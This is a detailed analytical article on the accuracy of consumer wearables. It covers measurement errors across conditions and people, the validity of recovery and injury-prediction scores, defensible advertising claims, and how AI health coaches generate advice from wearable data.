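### Wordings the studies could support

The table suggests a wording that each study could support and one that would go too far.

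| Study | Supportable | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Altini and Kinnunen | "In our own research on healthy volunteers, our model matched sleep-laboratory scoring of four stages 79% of the time" | "Our ring is 79% accurate" |
| Svensson and colleagues | "In 96 healthy adults, our Gen3 ring recognised 94% of sleep and about 74% of wakefulness" | "94% sleep staging accuracy" |
| Robbins and colleagues | "76% agreement on four stages in 35 healthy adults over one night" | "The most accurate sleep tracker" |
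| Herberger and colleagues | "Do not use this ring to diagnose a sleep disorder" | "Smart rings are no better than a coin flip" |
| Searles and colleagues | "Results may be less accurate for older adults" | Any single accuracy percentage |

Comparisons with rivals need particular care. Oura (2024) described its ring as "five percent more accurate than Apple Watch" because the ring had a kappa of 0.65 and the watch 0.60 in the study by Robbins and colleagues. Kappa isn't a percentage of correct labels, so a difference of 0.05 doesn't mean five more correct labels in every hundred. The study also included only three devices, too few to show that one of them is the best on the market.

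Oura could reword its 95% claim to say that the ring "recognised about 95% of sleep in studies of mostly healthy adults" and put the figure for wakefulness beside it. The claim would still describe earlier rings, because it appears on the Ring 5 product page but all five supporting studies date from 2024 or before, when the Ring 4 had only just come out. Oura could address this by having volunteers wear a Ring 5 and a Gen3 ring during the same nights of polysomnography and reporting how well each one did.

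## How accurate wearables are across measurements, people and conditions

Heart rate, steps and calories are quantities, unlike sleep stages, so researchers report how large a device's errors are. They use several statistics for this, and the same watch can look excellent or poor depending on which one they choose.

### Three ways to summarise errors

The error of a single reading is the device's number minus the reference number. For a whole set of readings:

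bias = average error

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the errors

mean absolute percentage error = average of (|error| ÷ reference number) × 100%

As in the sleep studies, the limits of agreement cover about 95% of the errors. The mean absolute percentage error ignores the direction of each error, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out as they do in the bias.

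Suppose four runners each have a true heart rate of 150 beats per minute, and their watches show 130, 140, 160 and 170. The bias is zero, although every watch is wrong by at least 10 beats. The mean absolute percentage error is 10%, and the limits of agreement are about 36 beats on either side of zero.

A low average error can hide large individual errors too. Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements*, had volunteers run to exhaustion on a treadmill while wearing a Google Pixel Watch 3 and a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity. The watch's mean absolute percentage error for heart rate was 2.73%, but its limits of agreement ran from 24 beats per minute too low to 20 too high. Two of the 33 runners accounted for much of that spread, with errors of up to 61 beats per minute. Without them, the limits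 were 12 too low and 8 too high. A buyer told that the watch was "97% accurate" wouldn't know that it worked well for most people and badly for a few.

Some studies report only a correlation, which is weaker evidence of accuracy because a watch that always reads 20 beats per minute higher than a chest strap still correlates perfectly with it.

### Typical errors, from steps to body fat

Several recent reviews cover most of what wearables measure. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* (Hogue, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) examined 47 studies published since 2002. *Keeping Pace with Wearables* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) summarised 24 systematic reviews and is intended to be updated with new ones. For measurements during sleep, *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared five devices with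 a chest strap over 536 nights in people's homes.

| Measurement | Reference method | Typical error | Main condition of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | A person counting, live or on video | Often under 5% in steady walking | Slow walking | Hogue and colleagues |
| Resting heart rate, overnight | Electrocardiogram | 2–3%, or 1–2 beats per minute | Poor contact with the skin | Dial and colleagues |
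| Heart rate in hard exercise | Electrocardiogram | About 3% on average, with much larger errors for a few people | Arm movement and sudden changes in effort | Lambe and colleagues |
| Overnight heart rate variability | Electrocardiogram | 6–16%, depending on the device | Movement and missed beats | Dial and colleagues |
| Energy expenditure | Indirect calorimetry, which analyses the air a person breathes | 10–40% | High body weight | Hogue and colleagues |
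| Maximal oxygen uptake | Exercise to exhaustion with breath analysis | 5–13% | Very high fitness | Lepley and colleagues |
| Blood oxygen | Arterial blood test or medical oximeter | Up to 2 percentage points on average | Dark skin, movement | Doherty and colleagues |
| Body fat | Dual X-ray absorptiometry (DEXA) | Varies by device and grows with body fat | Changes in hydration | Lepley and colleagues |

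Step counts are reliable for healthy people walking at an ordinary pace. AppleInsider's *New study reveals where the Apple Watch gets fitness data right* reports a somewhat higher average error, 8.17%, from a University of Mississippi analysis of 56 Apple Watch studies. Errors are much larger when people walk slowly. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* compared devices in healthy people and people with leg injuries. At slow speed, the Apple Watch typically missed 29% of steps, and the Fitbit Charge 3 typically recorded none. An accuracy figure from healthy walkers would poorly support an advertisement aimed at people recovering from knee surgery.

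Wrist devices measure heart rate very well during sleep, but less well as physical effort increases. Hogue and colleagues report that some watches lose data and become less accurate above 160 beats per minute. Lepley and colleagues report that readings can also lag behind the actual heart rate when effort changes quickly. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring for patients* that several reviews reported lower accuracy during cycling. They searched for those reviews in February 2023, so their results mostly describe older devices.

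The ranking of devices for heart rate variability depends on the statistic used. Dial and colleagues measured a mean absolute percentage error of 6% for the Oura Gen 4 ring, 7% for the Gen 3 and 8% for the WHOOP 4.0, but the WHOOP had the smallest bias of the five devices tested, at less than a millisecond. Oura and WHOOP could therefore each truthfully advertise the result that favors its own product.

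The comparison was slightly unfair to WHOOP, whose software gives more weight to the last period of deep sleep. The researchers compared its reading with an average over the whole night, so some of the measured error may come from this difference in definition. All 536 nights came from 13 healthy adults, so the study is better evidence of how errors vary between nights than between people.

A specification sheet can't replace this kind of test. Lepley and colleagues cite research in which optical sensors that took 40–50 samples a second had biases above 20% for heart rate variability. WHOOP's band takes 52 samples a second but had a far smaller bias.

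Calorie counts are the least reliable of the common measurements. The Pixel Watch's average error was 15%, but for individual runners it ranged from 2% to 49%. Overall, the watch read about 5% too low. ICT&Health's *Smartwatches overestimate calories burned during exercise* describes an experiment in which four other watches consistently read too high. Its 58 volunteers pedalled a recumbent exercise bike rather than running. The two results don't contradict each other, because the watches, activities and people differed, but neither supports a general claim that watches read high or low.

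### A fitness estimate can have almost no bias and still be far off

Maximal oxygen uptake is the most oxygen a person can use in hard exercise, measured in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. Lambe and colleagues found that the Pixel Watch underestimated it by only 0.53 on average, but the limits of agreement ran from 12.56 too low to 11.50 too high. A runner with a true value of 50 could therefore see a reading from about 37 to 62. When the researchers sorted people into fitness bands based on population percentiles, the watch put 8 of 26 people in the right band and another 14 in a neighbouring one.

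*Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (2025), from the same Dublin university, found a much larger bias in Apple's watches, which read 6.07 too low on average, with limits from 18.26 too low to 6.11 too high. Lambe and colleagues describe the Pixel Watch as agreeing better with the laboratory, which is true only on average, because the distance between the limits is about 24 in both studies. Adding six to every Apple reading would remove the bias, and the two products would then perform about equally well. A constant correction would not fix the Pixel Watch's errors, because they go in both directions.

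How the device makes its estimate also matters. In a pooled analysis of 14 studies that Doherty and colleagues summarise, estimates based on exercise had almost no bias and limits of about 10 on either side. Estimates made at rest were 2.17 too high on average, with limits from 13.07 too low to 17.41 too high. (The abstract of the review mistakenly gives these spreads as percentages, which an advertiser could easily copy.)

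### Smart scales and body fat

Some watches estimate body fat with a weak electrical current, as Garmin's smart scale does. Lepley and colleagues report that these watch estimates correlate strongly with DEXA scans, but that the errors grow with body fat and differ between men and women. A product tested on lean athletes might therefore be less accurate for the people most interested in losing fat.

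These results don't transfer directly to smart scales, because a watch sends its current through the arms and upper body, while Garmin's scale sends it through the legs. Dehydration is a problem for both designs because it raises the body's electrical resistance, which can make the software overestimate body fat. Standard protocols therefore have people fast, avoid exercise and rest before a measurement. Few customers will do all that before stepping on a scale, so results from these protocols may overstate the scale's accuracy at home.

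A scale's ability to track changes in body fat needs its own test, as with cuffless blood pressure. If a scale always overestimates someone's body fat by five percentage points, it can still show a real loss of two points. But if the error varies with how much the person drank that morning, an apparent loss of two points may reflect only a change in hydration.

### Skin tone and optical sensors

Lepley and colleagues explain that melanin, the pigment in skin, can weaken the green-light signal used to measure heart rate and make readings too low. Blood oxygen sensors compare red and infrared light, and melanin can distort the ratio and make the reading too high. The blood oxygen error is more dangerous because it can hide a shortage of oxygen.

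The physics is fairly clear, but researchers disagree about how much skin tone affects heart rate readings. *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a 2025 review, concludes that darker skin increases errors, as do two of the reviews that Kaplan and colleagues collected. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed and note that none had measured melanin in the skin.

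Differences in study design could explain much of the disagreement. Many researchers use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types partly by how it reacts to the sun, so people of the same type can differ in pigmentation. Mulholland and colleagues measured the skin colour of 28 adults with a colorimeter and tested them at rest, during exercise and in recovery.

The choice of exercise also matters. If movement and pigment both weaken the signal, an effect might appear only when someone with dark skin exercises hard. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the Fitbit Charge 5 for this interaction by comparing light, medium and darker skin at rest and at increasing intensities on a stationary bike. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina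 and colleagues, 2026) tested four watches on 58 people and also examined body composition. Its sample included no one from either end of the Fitzpatrick scale, so it can't show how the watches perform on the lightest or darkest skin.

Many other validation studies can't show whether skin tone affects accuracy. Sicbaldi, Bartoli and colleagues (2026), in *Is my smartwatch a valid witness?*, reviewed 39 studies of watches released since 2019, and only five reported skin type. Of the 34 people in the Pixel Watch study, 32 had one of the three lightest skin types, and none had either of the two darkest. Its heart rate result therefore doesn't support a claim that the watch works on every skin tone. Researchers have studied the effect of skin tone on the accuracy of heart rate variability readings even less.

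Tattoo ink can interfere with optical heart rate readings more than natural skin pigment does. In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity*, Navalta, Perez and colleagues (2025) put an optical armband on the tattooed skin of 25 people and measured an average error of 22.9% at rest and 5.1% during running. Part of that gap arises because heart rate is lower at rest, so the same error is a larger percentage. An error of 10 beats per minute is 17% of 60 but about 7% of 150. The armband probably still made larger errors at rest, since the measured percentages would correspond to about 14 and 8 beats per minute at those two heart rates.

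### Body size, age, sex and illness

One review covered by Kaplan and colleagues found that heart rate readings were more accurate for overweight people than for others, but step counts were less accurate. Step counts were also less accurate for older people. Another review reported average errors in the Apple Watch's calorie estimates ranging from 14% to 211%, with larger errors in men and people with a high body mass index.

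The second review found that the Apple Watch overestimated women's calories and underestimated men's, while the first found smaller errors in studies with more women. These findings don't conflict, because one is about the direction of the error and the other about its size. A company that reported only an average for everyone could hide both, since the women's errors would partly cancel the men's.

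Illness doesn't always make readings worse. *Accuracy of Apple Watch to Measure Cardiovascular Indices* (Khushhal, Mohamed and Elsayed, 2025) reports excellent agreement on heart rate in 260 cardiac patients at rest and during mild to moderate exercise. In the reviews Kaplan and colleagues examined, an Apple Watch was more accurate for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, than for people without it. But a Fitbit Blaze read too low in cardiac patients, as did a Fitbit Charge HR in adults with cystic fibrosis during exercise. Results from one group of patients may therefore not hold for another.

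Detecting an irregular rhythm is a separate task from counting beats. Doherty and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which smartwatches detected essentially all arrhythmias and correctly cleared 95% of people without one. Even at that accuracy, most alerts could be wrong in the general population. If 10 in every 1,000 people have an arrhythmia, the watch would flag all 10 and about 50 healthy people. An advertisement that mentioned only the 100% detection rate would leave out these false alarms. Other reviews report much lower detection rates, including 41% for an Apple Watch.

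### How much of the market researchers have tested

Doherty and colleagues listed 310 consumer wearables released since 2003 and found validation studies for 34 (11%). They assumed that each device measures five things: steps, heart rate, sleep, physical activity and energy expenditure. That makes 1,550 combinations of device and measurement, of which researchers had tested only 54 (3.5%).

These percentages probably understate the amount of testing, because the researchers counted only studies that appeared in the reviews they had collected. An obscure watch also counts as much as a bestseller. However, "validated" here means only that someone tested the device, so the 11% includes any watches that failed.

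The share of wearables with independent validation is higher in a newer database. Schoenmakers, Saygin and colleagues (2025), in *Stress in action wearables database*, searched for studies of 54 wearables, including some research and clinical devices. They found independent validation for 22 and no studies at all for 31. They chose the 54 partly for being easy to use or already having relatively good evidence, so the higher share isn't good evidence that testing has improved since 2024.

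Research also concentrates on a few brands. The vendor Momentum describes a January 2026 meta-analysis that pooled 82 studies of the Apple Watch alone. Garmin had released 72 of the 310 devices on Doherty's list and Apple only 14, yet researchers had tested Fitbit and Apple most. Studies of a famous watch are weak evidence for the accuracy of a cheaper one with a similar sensor.

### New models and silent updates

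Much of the research is about products that stores no longer sell. Sicbaldi and colleagues read 130 papers in full and rejected 66 because the watches dated from before 2019. Even new research can be out of date when it is published, because manufacturers typically release new hardware every year and update the software several times in between. Lambe and colleagues, for example, finished testing the Pixel Watch 3 in August 2025 and published in September 2026.

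A new model of a wearable can perform very differently from an earlier one or much the same, and buyers can't tell which from the product names. Doherty and colleagues report that the first Apple Watch series miscounted wheelchair pushes by 20.6% on average, and the fourth by 9.2%. In Dial and colleagues' study of overnight heart rate, the Oura Gen 3 and Gen 4 rings performed almost identically.

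Software updates are harder to track because they can change a watch's calculations without changing how it looks. Sicbaldi and colleagues warn that companies may alter their algorithms without notice. An update could make a watch more accurate for runners but less accurate for cyclists. If a study didn't record the firmware version, readers couldn't tell which version produced its results.

Researchers disagree about how far results for older devices apply to newer ones. Schoenmakers and colleagues used studies of the Fitbit Charge 4 to help rate the Charge 5, assuming that similar models perform similarly unless the hardware or software changes a lot. They admit that this judgment was subjective. Lambe and colleagues decline to infer the Pixel Watch's accuracy from earlier Fitbits, even though it uses Fitbit's algorithms. Relying on older results is reasonable for a scientist choosing a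 device for a study, who needs only a good guess. But a company that advertises a specific percentage needs to know that the figure still holds, and only the company knows exactly what it changed.

### Laboratory tests, everyday tests and company studies

Researchers can control effort and use the best reference equipment in a laboratory, so it is the right place to test whether a watch measures heart rate accurately at 180 beats per minute, or whether its calorie estimates are wrong during cycling. Laboratory tests can't show how accurate the watch is when someone wears it loosely while cooking. Sicbaldi and colleagues found that 32 of the 39 studies they reviewed took place only in a laboratory or hospital, and that just two followed people through ordinary daily activities.

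Everyday tests capture those conditions but usually have a weaker reference. Researchers often check step counts against another motion sensor, which also makes errors. For energy use, they can use doubly labelled water, a drink containing traceable forms of hydrogen and oxygen. This method gives a good total over many days but can't show whether the watch was right about a single run. The watch's errors can also cancel out over a long period, so an accurate weekly total doesn't support a claim about individual workouts.

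The Pixel Watch study combined the two approaches for maximal oxygen uptake. Volunteers took the reference test in the laboratory, then wore the watch at home and recorded outdoor runs until it produced an estimate. Eight of the 34 got no estimate within the week allowed because they wore the watch too little or recorded too few runs. A laboratory test alone wouldn't have revealed this problem, which matters to buyers who want an estimate.

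Unlike outsiders, manufacturers have the raw sensor data, know which software version they are testing, and can test a product before it goes on sale. American advertising law effectively requires such testing if they want to publish an accuracy figure at launch. But manufacturers can choose which results to publish, and Schoenmakers and colleagues consider independent studies typically less biased. Independent funding doesn't make a small or outdated study strong, however, and a company's study can be good evidence if outsiders can check it. If the company publishes each volunteer's errors along with the firmware version, outsiders can see whether a low average came from consistently good readings or from large errors that cancelled out.

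## Recovery scores and sports predictions

Researchers can check a watch's heart rate readings against an electrocardiogram, but no instrument measures recovery or readiness. Companies calculate recovery and readiness scores from other measurements, so a score can be meaningless even if every measurement behind it is accurate. Sports predictions are easier to check, because researchers can compare a predicted race time or injury with what happens to the runner.

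### How a score combines its inputs

A typical recovery score compares several measurements with the wearer's own baseline, then gives each one a weight. Companies keep their formulas secret, but an invented one shows the principle:

score = 50 + 30 × (0.6*v* − 0.2*r* + 0.2*s*)

Here *v* is last night's heart rate variability, *r* is resting heart rate and *s* is hours of sleep. The software subtracts the person's recent average from each value and divides the result by the night-to-night standard deviation. Resting heart rate has a minus sign because a higher rate counts against recovery.

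Suppose someone's heart rate variability averages 60 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and last night it was 50. That makes *v* equal to −1. If resting heart rate and sleep were each one standard deviation above average, *r* and *s* are both 1, and the score is

50 + 30 × (−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2) = 32,

which would be red on WHOOP's colour scale. A rival might use the same data but give sleep a weight of 0.6 and heart rate variability only 0.2. Its score would be 56, a comfortable yellow. Both products could have measured everything perfectly, and the wearer still wouldn't know whether to train.

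The formula compares people with their own baseline, so an Olympic rower and an exhausted new parent both get 50 after a night that is average for them. If someone's heart rate variability falls from 60 to 50 over several months, the baseline falls too, and the score drifts back to 50. The formula can also penalise people twice for one bad night, because poor sleep often lowers heart rate variability.

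WHOOP's Strain score adds up cardiovascular and muscular effort over the day on a scale from 0 to 21, where each additional point takes more effort than the last. Its Stress Monitor compares heart rate and heart rate variability with a 14-day baseline and uses motion data to separate stress from exercise. But excitement and anxiety can both raise the heart rate of someone sitting still, so the result is probably closer to a measure of arousal than of distress.

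### What the makers disclose

Lepley and colleagues cite a systematic evaluation of 14 composite scores from ten manufacturers, including Fitbit, Garmin, Oura, Polar, Samsung and WHOOP. Twelve of the scores used heart rate variability, 11 used resting heart rate, and ten used sleep duration. None of the companies disclosed its exact formula, and few offered empirical evidence that the score itself was valid. More often, the companies had evidence about the inputs or a theory of why the inputs should matter. Polar concedes in its white paper that there is no gold standard for assessing recovery.

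Scores with similar names can also have different inputs. Fitbit's readiness score uses sleep, heart rate variability and resting heart rate. Garmin's adds recent training load, and Oura's adds body temperature. A study of one company's readiness score is therefore weak evidence for claims about another's.

Outsiders can partly reconstruct a secret scoring formula. *Recovery and Readiness Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* modelled a readiness score from its inputs with a typical error of about 3.5 points, and found that sleep contributed most. Such a model helps explain how the score is calculated, but even a perfect one wouldn't show that people with higher scores are more ready to train.

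### What a valid recovery score would have to do

Construct validity means that a score represents the thing it is named after. A recovery score should fall after an exhausting week or during an illness, rise with rest, and broadly agree with other signs of recovery, such as performance in a time trial. Some of this agreement can be circular. If the formula deducts points for yesterday's training, the score will fall after hard training regardless of the body's condition, so researchers need to check it against measures the formula doesn't use.

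Test-retest reliability means that a score stays about the same when the thing it represents hasn't changed. This is hard to test for recovery, which changes from day to day, but researchers could put two identical bands on the same person for a night, or follow rested people through an uneventful week. If they found that random error had a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two mornings' scores would have a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11, even when recovery hadn't changed. Changes of up to 22 points would then be common, so a drop from 60 to 45 would mean very little.

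The 2026 review *Nutritional Strategies for Recovery–Adaptation Coupling After Exercise* advises against classifying readiness from a single reading. It recommends repeating uncertain measurements and looking for a change that persists or that other evidence supports. Its revised monitoring scheme dropped a green, amber and red classification, a format several consumer products use.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome. A morning recovery score, for example, might forecast that day's running performance or illness in the following week. It should also do this better than a simpler method, such as asking people how they feel, which is free.

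### Comparing scores with how people feel and perform

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Monitoring Sleep and Nightly Recovery with Wrist-Worn Wearables* (Nuuttila, Schäfer Olstad and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 24 recreational runners wore a Polar watch during three weeks of normal training, two weeks of overload with a planned 80% increase in training load, and one easy week. During the overload, the runners reported much more strain and muscle soreness, but their average overnight heart rate, heart rate variability and sleep score barely changed.

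That could mean the watch missed something the runners could feel. But their times over 3,000 metres improved by 1.2% on average after the overload, so most of them may have been coping well, as the overnight data suggested. Soreness is normal after harder training and doesn't necessarily mean the training is failing.

The differences between runners were more informative. Polar calculates an "ANS (autonomic nervous system) charge" by comparing heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate with the wearer's usual levels over the past 28 days. Runners with a higher average charge during the overload tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.60 between average charge and change in running time. Polar's separate sleep charge had no significant correlation with improvement.

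This is preliminary evidence of predictive validity. Nuuttila and colleagues calculated 50 correlations between recovery measures and running times. If none of the relationships were real, two or three would still be expected to pass the usual test of significance. Nine did, although many of the measures overlap. The sample was small, and some of the researchers were affiliated with Polar. The result also concerns a two-week average, so it doesn't support a claim that this morning's number shows whether someone should train today. During the overload, the watch gave a negative overall notification on 38% of nights, even though the group got faster.

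Asking people how ready they feel to train might work as well as a recovery score. In *Monitoring fatigue state with heart rate‐based and subjective methods during intensified training*, runners' ratings of their own readiness to train fell more among those with suspected overreaching than among those who responded well. Overreaching is a state in which training has outpaced recovery. A company that advertises its score as better than intuition would need to compare it with ratings like these.

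*Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables* (Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) followed 39 WHOOP users for three months to see whether their wearable data agreed with how they felt. Average heart rate variability was practically the same on days when people felt stressed (63.5 milliseconds) as on days when they didn't (63.1). It was slightly higher when they felt recovered (64.5 against 61.7), but lower when they felt energised (64.1 against 66.9). Alcohol had a much larger association with heart rate variability, which averaged 54.5 milliseconds with alcohol and 66.2 without.

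The study, which PepsiCo funded, is a weaker test of WHOOP's Recovery score than it may appear. Ungaro and colleagues tested raw heart rate variability, whereas the score also uses other inputs and compares people with their own baselines. Their analysis also didn't properly account for repeated answers from the same people. If people with naturally high variability reported more stress, that could hide a real drop in variability on each person's stressful days.

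In a 2023 study of elite swimmers, WHOOP's Recovery score did not correlate significantly with the swimmers' self-reported stress or recovery, even though heart rate variability, one of the score's inputs, was lower in swimmers who reported more stress. In that small group, combining the inputs seems to have lost information that heart rate variability contained.

Self-ratings are also an imperfect standard for checking recovery scores. In *Validating Subjective Ratings with Wearable Data for a Nuanced Understanding of Load-Recovery*, Spetz, Rogestedt and colleagues (2025) followed 20 elite endurance athletes for a year and compared their self-ratings with wearable data and a mood questionnaire. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.81, with large differences between individuals. The athletes entered their ratings in an app that calculates a readiness score, but the researchers left the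 score out of the analysis. The score's developer, svexa, which employed some of the researchers, therefore can't cite the study as validation of the score.

A recovery score can also affect how users feel. Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026), in *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, interviewed 17 regular exercisers who used WHOOP or Oura. One described feeling negative straight away when the morning score was low and uplifted when it was high. If customers report that their score matches how they feel, the score may have influenced the feeling. A fair test would have people rate their recovery before seeing the score, or without seeing it at all.

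### Race times, shots and swings

A race prediction can be checked directly against the finishing time. The maker of a running watch could collect the predictions it showed on the morning of a race and compare them with the official results. The maker would have to include the runners who did badly and separate hot or hilly races from easy ones. It should also report the typical size of the errors, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

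Many predictions start from estimated maximal oxygen uptake, so errors in that estimate carry over to them. As a rough illustration, suppose overestimating fitness by 10% makes a watch overestimate running speed by 10%. A runner capable of finishing 10 kilometres in 50 minutes would see a predicted time of about 45.5 minutes. Starting at that pace could easily ruin the race, so the prediction can affect the result the company later uses to check it.

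Tracking improvement is a separate problem. The runners in the Polar study took almost 13 minutes to run 3,000 metres, so their 1.2% improvement was about nine seconds. A predictor with a constant error could still detect that gain, but one whose errors vary by several per cent from week to week couldn't reliably detect it.

Some claims about shots and swings are harder to verify than others. Checking a tennis app's forehand count requires a video of the session and a person to count the strokes the app missed, falsely detected or mislabelled. For speed and body movement, Lepley and colleagues list radar, timing gates and optical motion capture among the reference methods. They report that wrist devices are generally better at counting rhythmic movements than at estimating details such as stride length or how long a foot stays on the ground. Those results concern walking and running, but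 a golf sensor on the wrist has a similar limitation because it doesn't directly measure the angle of the club face at impact.

Even if a sensor measures wrist speed perfectly, a company that sells a "swing score" has to show that swings with higher scores tend to produce better shots. It could have golfers of different abilities hit 50 balls each, then compare each swing's score with where the ball landed. If a high score only means that the swing resembles a professional's, an amateur with an unusual but effective swing could get a low score.

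### When most injury alerts are wrong

An injury forecast is harder to judge than a predicted race time because one result can't refute it. A 10% risk is compatible with the person getting hurt or not. Researchers therefore check calibration, or whether events happen as often as predicted. Among runs that a watch gives a 2% risk, about 2% should end in injury.

The base rate, how often injuries happen overall, matters when evaluating injury predictions. In *How much running is too much?*, Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues (2025) followed 5,205 runners, of whom 1,820 reported an overuse injury during 588,071 recorded runs, or about 0.3% per run.

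Now imagine a watch that gives an alert before 80% of the runs that will end in injury, and before only 10% of the others. In 100,000 runs at this base rate, the results would be:

| | Injury | No injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 240 | 9,970 | 10,210 |
| No alert | 60 | 89,730 | 89,790 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 240 of the 10,210 alerts, about 2.4%, would be followed by an injury. The company could truthfully advertise that the watch "detects 80% of injuries" or is "90% accurate", although a watch that never gave an alert would be 99.7% accurate.

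The hypothetical alert is still informative, since the risk of injury after it is about eight times the usual risk, and a runner might sensibly shorten a run because of it. A message giving the risk as 2.4% would be well calibrated, whereas "You are about to get injured" would be wrong about 42 times out of 43. But calibration isn't sufficient, because a watch that assigned every run the usual risk of 0.3% would be perfectly calibrated and still not help a runner decide which run to skip.

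### The training-load ratio

The best-known injury forecast in sports analytics is the acute:chronic workload ratio, which divides recent training by longer-term training. Someone who ran 30 kilometres this week after averaging 20 a week has a ratio of 1.5. The idea is that injuries happen when people do much more than they have prepared for. Samsung includes the ratio in its Energy Score, and Aarhus University's *Everything we thought about running injury development was wrong, study shows* reports that several makers of sports watches use it.

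*Wearable sensors for monitoring the internal and external workload of the athlete* describes an early study of elite cricket fast bowlers, who had a 4% chance of injury in the next week when their workload ratio was below 1. At 1.5 or more, the risk was two to four times as high, so at least 84% of the bowlers with high ratios would still have avoided injury that week. Yet in 2021, *Wearable Technology and Analytics as a Complementary Toolkit to Optimize Workload* described the ratio as the "gold-standard" for sorting athletes by injury risk.

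Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play in the Acute to Chronic Workload*, tested whether the ratio's denominator, long-term training load, contributed anything. Using published data, they replaced each athlete's long-term load with a fixed or randomly generated number. If preparation matters as the theory supposes, this should remove much of the ratio's value. They concluded that the real ratio had no predictive advantage over the altered versions and that statistical artefacts inflated its association with injury. They recommended abandoning both the ratio and the theory behind it.

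Newer evidence is less uniformly negative, but it doesn't make the injury forecast reliable. Ding, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports*, pooled 16 studies of 797 athletes and found a modest association between high ratios and injury, equivalent to about 1.9 times the odds. If 5% of players normally got injured in a given period, about 9% of those with high ratios would, so most alerts would still be false alarms.

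The association was also almost the same for contact injuries as for non-contact ones, which doesn't fit the theory well because collisions have less to do with preparation. Players with high ratios may simply have spent more time on the field. Ding and colleagues found almost no association with injuries that made athletes miss training or matches, which are presumably the injuries athletes care about most. They also warn that cause and effect may be reversed, because a player with early symptoms may train differently before anyone records an injury. They don't support using the ratio alone to predict injuries.

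The pooled studies excluded recreational athletes and individual sports, so they are poor evidence for a watch sold to joggers. The studies of runners are even less favourable. Frandsen and colleagues found that higher ratios were associated with lower injury rates, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Assessing the relationship between training load and injury in ultramarathon runners* found no significant effect. Rasmus Nielsen, who led the research behind the Frandsen study, told Aarhus University that runners are relying on "an algorithm that cannot predict injury risk at all".

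Nielsen's group found a stronger link between injury and the length of single runs. Runners who more than doubled their longest run of the past 30 days had 2.28 times the injury rate of those who stayed within 10% of it. But the rate was slightly higher for increases of 10–30% than for increases of 30–100%, so it didn't rise steadily with the size of the increase.

Nielsen hopes that watches will one day use a free algorithm from the group to show a green, yellow or red light during a run. The low base rate of injury would limit that product too. If the usual risk of injury on a run is 0.3%, more than doubling the runner's longest run raises it to only about 0.7%, so over 99% of such runs would not end in injury. A red light could still be good advice, but its maker shouldn't advertise it as a prediction that the runner will get hurt.

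### Can a recovery score be false?

Companies attach a meaning to the recovery scores they sell. WHOOP, for example, calls Recovery "a daily measure of how prepared your body is to perform". A company could argue that its score is whatever its formula produces, so a score of 64 can't be wrong unless the software makes an arithmetic mistake, but that argument works only for a number presented without such a description.

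Any reasonable reading of this claim implies that people are, on average, better prepared on green mornings than on red ones. No instrument measures preparedness, but researchers could still test the claim by hiding the scores from a group of runners and having them run the same time trial on many mornings. If they ran equally well on red and green mornings, and felt equally ready beforehand, the claim would be seriously in doubt. The FTC could ask the company for such a comparison, but a buyer suing in California would probably have to pay for one.

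The company could fairly argue that preparedness covers more than running, including mental stress and resistance to illness, but it should then specify which outcomes the score is supposed to track. If it accepts no result as evidence against the score, a buyer learns nothing from a high score. The company also can't dismiss the score as a vague impression while using it to recommend a day of rest.

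The more precisely a company presents a recovery score, the more it has to prove. Separate colours imply that crossing from yellow to red matters, although the boundary may be arbitrary. A percentage implies an amount of something, but nobody can identify what a 64% recovery score is a percentage of. A company that can't support these implications could instead report that "your heart rate variability was lower than usual last night", which requires only an accurate sensor and a sound baseline.

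## Advice generated by AI coaches

An app can produce the line "your heart rate variability was lower than usual last night" from a template that its maker wrote and checked in advance. An AI coach writes new sentences for each user and usually adds a recommendation, such as a rest day or an earlier bedtime. Its maker therefore has to support claims about advice that nobody at the company has read.

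### How an app turns records into advice

*How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes how Google's coach answers questions, using "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" as an example. One language model handles the conversation and identifies what the user wants to know. A second fetches the sleep and workout records, checks that there is enough recent data, and can write and run code to compare nights after exercise with other nights. A third, set up for a field such as fitness, can draw up a plan. The first model then writes a reply that takes account of the user's baseline, population averages and earlier chats.

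The model that writes the advice may not receive the sensor signal. A sample prompt in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) lists a person's age, weight and height, followed by summaries such as an average of 75.33 minutes of deep sleep a night. If the wearable overestimates deep sleep, or the app supplies a meaningless readiness score, the coach can do every later step correctly and still give bad advice.

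An AI coach's memory of its user can introduce other errors. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's system condenses what users say into short notes, so "I love bananas" becomes "Likes bananas". Newer notes replace older ones that conflict with them, and some notes expire. If a note about a knee injury expired too early, the coach might recommend a run.

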